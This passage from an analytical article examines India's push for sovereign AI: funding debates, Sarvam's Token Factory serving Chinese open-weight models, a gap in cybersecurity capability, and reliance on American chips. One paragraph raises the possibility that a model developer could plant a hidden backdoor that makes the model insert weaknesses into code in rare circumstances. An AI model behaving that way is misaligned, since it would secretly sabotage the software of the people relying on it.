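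Hemant Mohapatra, a partner at the investment firm Lightspeed, replied that talent and access to computing matter more than capital. The fund would also be small compared with American spending. Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026) compares the two countries' investment. Krutrim, an Indian startup that once built its own models, now sells cloud services. Rhodium Group finds that India's attempts to build frontier models from scratch have "run into walls".

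Supporters can answer that India does not have to match the best model and only needs one good enough to keep essential services running if Washington withdraws the others. That goal is reasonable, but a fund as large as Pai's makes sense only if India intends to compete at the frontier. Sarvam's computing cost about ₹2.5 billion, and Pai's fund could pay for 200 efforts of that size every year.

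Infosys co-founder Nandan Nilekani and TCS chairman N. Chandrasekaran have argued that practical uses of AI in companies could create more value than joining the race to build the largest models, according to Outlook Business. A bank that uses AI to process loans faster benefits no matter who trained the model, and foreign companies are already paying to make models better and cheaper. India also has an unusually large industry that installs software for other companies, which Rhodium Group sees as a strategic route for American AI to reach businesses worldwide.

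Infosys and TCS would profit from this strategy, but that doesn't make it wrong. Its weakness, as the June order showed, is that an application stops working when its model becomes unavailable. Developers can reduce this risk by designing applications to work with several models. They still have to test each substitute, because instructions that work well with Claude may produce poor summaries from Sarvam's model. A bank that has rehearsed the switch could normally use the best foreign model and change to an Indian one in an emergency.

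Sahdev argues that public money should go to data instead of chips, because computing gets cheaper without India's help while good data in Indian languages has to be produced. The idle chips support this argument, at least for translation and voice services. It is less persuasive for security, where a model needs to understand source code and better Marathi data would hardly help. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions,Where is Its AI Industry?*, object that the government backs selected companies without building the wider industry they need. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the government could acquire a small stake in one of these companies in return for its computing support.

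### Chinese models on Indian machines

Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, favours smaller and open models, including Chinese ones. India could use them now instead of first spending years training a replacement, and neither the US nor the Chinese government can switch off a copy that an Indian company has downloaded.

Sarvam adopted part of this approach in mid-November. Its Token Factory lets customers use Sarvam's own model and open-weight models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, all running on machines in India. Many people objected online because Sarvam was known as a champion of Indian AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026).

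Sarvam's other co-founder, Pratyush Kumar, replied that the service runs on chips the company obtained without government support. He added that India uses a few trillion tokens a day and imports most of them. S. Krishnan of MeitY said on 25 November that the government had found no misuse of its support and that AI companies need revenue, according to Webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026).

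Krishnan also said that government departments use open-weight models because this "ensures" that "the data does not leak out of the country". However, the data stays in India only if the model runs on machines there. An official who used DeepSeek's own online service would send data abroad, even though the model's weights are public. Open weights let the government choose where to run a model. Krishnan did not say which country's models the government had chosen.

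A more serious objection to Chinese models is that a developer could train one to misbehave in rare circumstances, for example by inserting a weakness into code it writes. Users might not detect this by testing the model or inspecting its weights. Coverage of Token Factory reports no such defect. The danger is small for loan summaries on an isolated machine, because the model cannot send the file anywhere and the clerk can check the result. A ministry writing software for Aadhaar would have more reason to worry, although it should also review code from an American model.

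Chinese companies could also stop publishing their weights. India would keep the versions it had, but it would lose the free improvements that Vembu's proposal depends on. It could train the downloaded models further on Indian data, which costs much less than training one from scratch and would give Indian engineers some of the skills that supporters of a national model want.

### The gap in cybersecurity

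In June, India had few proven alternatives to the leading foreign models for cybersecurity, advanced coding and complex work by AI agents, according to TechRepublic. Sarvam's November model does not appear to have closed this gap. Its published comparisons cover following instructions, chat, using software tools and Indian languages, but not whether a model can find an unknown flaw in a payment program and write an exploit for it.

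Newer models had meanwhile surpassed Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the UK institute's hardened network in every run, and no Indian or open-weight model is known to have done the same. If the government steered critical sectors away from foreign models, those sectors would lack the best tools for checking their software.

A bank gains most from controlling the computers that run a model when it uses the model for security work. With an open-weight model, it could search all its source code for flaws without revealing the code, or a list of unfixed flaws, to a foreign company. CERT-In has practised this kind of work using substitutes for Mythos, but has not said whether they were open-weight models.

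Open-weight models are still worth using to find security flaws. Attackers can download them too, so a bank that runs the same models on its own code has a good chance of finding the flaws those attackers would find. The bank could fix those flaws first and then send less sensitive parts of the code to a stronger American model.

### American chips

"Sovereign AI is only as sovereign as the hardware it runs on," Raghavan said when Sarvam announced its agreement with C-DAC. By that standard, none of the Indian projects is fully sovereign. Business Standard names Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google, all American companies, as sources of the mission's chips. Sarvam also relied on Nvidia's networking equipment and training software to make its 4,096 chips work together, according to Nvidia. Business Today's *India's AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) describes India's dependence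 on both foreign software frameworks and foreign computing.

Washington's AI Diffusion Rule, since rescinded, would have left India outside the group of countries with the easiest access to advanced chips, according to TechRepublic. The Commerce Department could still restrict chip sales to India by sending Nvidia a letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June.

A chip ban would hurt India more slowly than the loss of a hosted model. The card in Pune would keep producing loan summaries, and the 38,000 chips in the IndiaAI Mission would not stop working immediately, though American export rules could still apply to them. India would run short of chips when existing ones failed or when Sarvam wanted thousands of newer ones to train its next model. Rhodium's analysis suggests a ban is unlikely for now, because the United States needs more computing capacity than it has at home and wants India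 to host some of it.

India could eventually design its own replacement processors, as BharatGen and L&T intend. It would then need a factory able to make advanced processors, and most such factories are in Taiwan.
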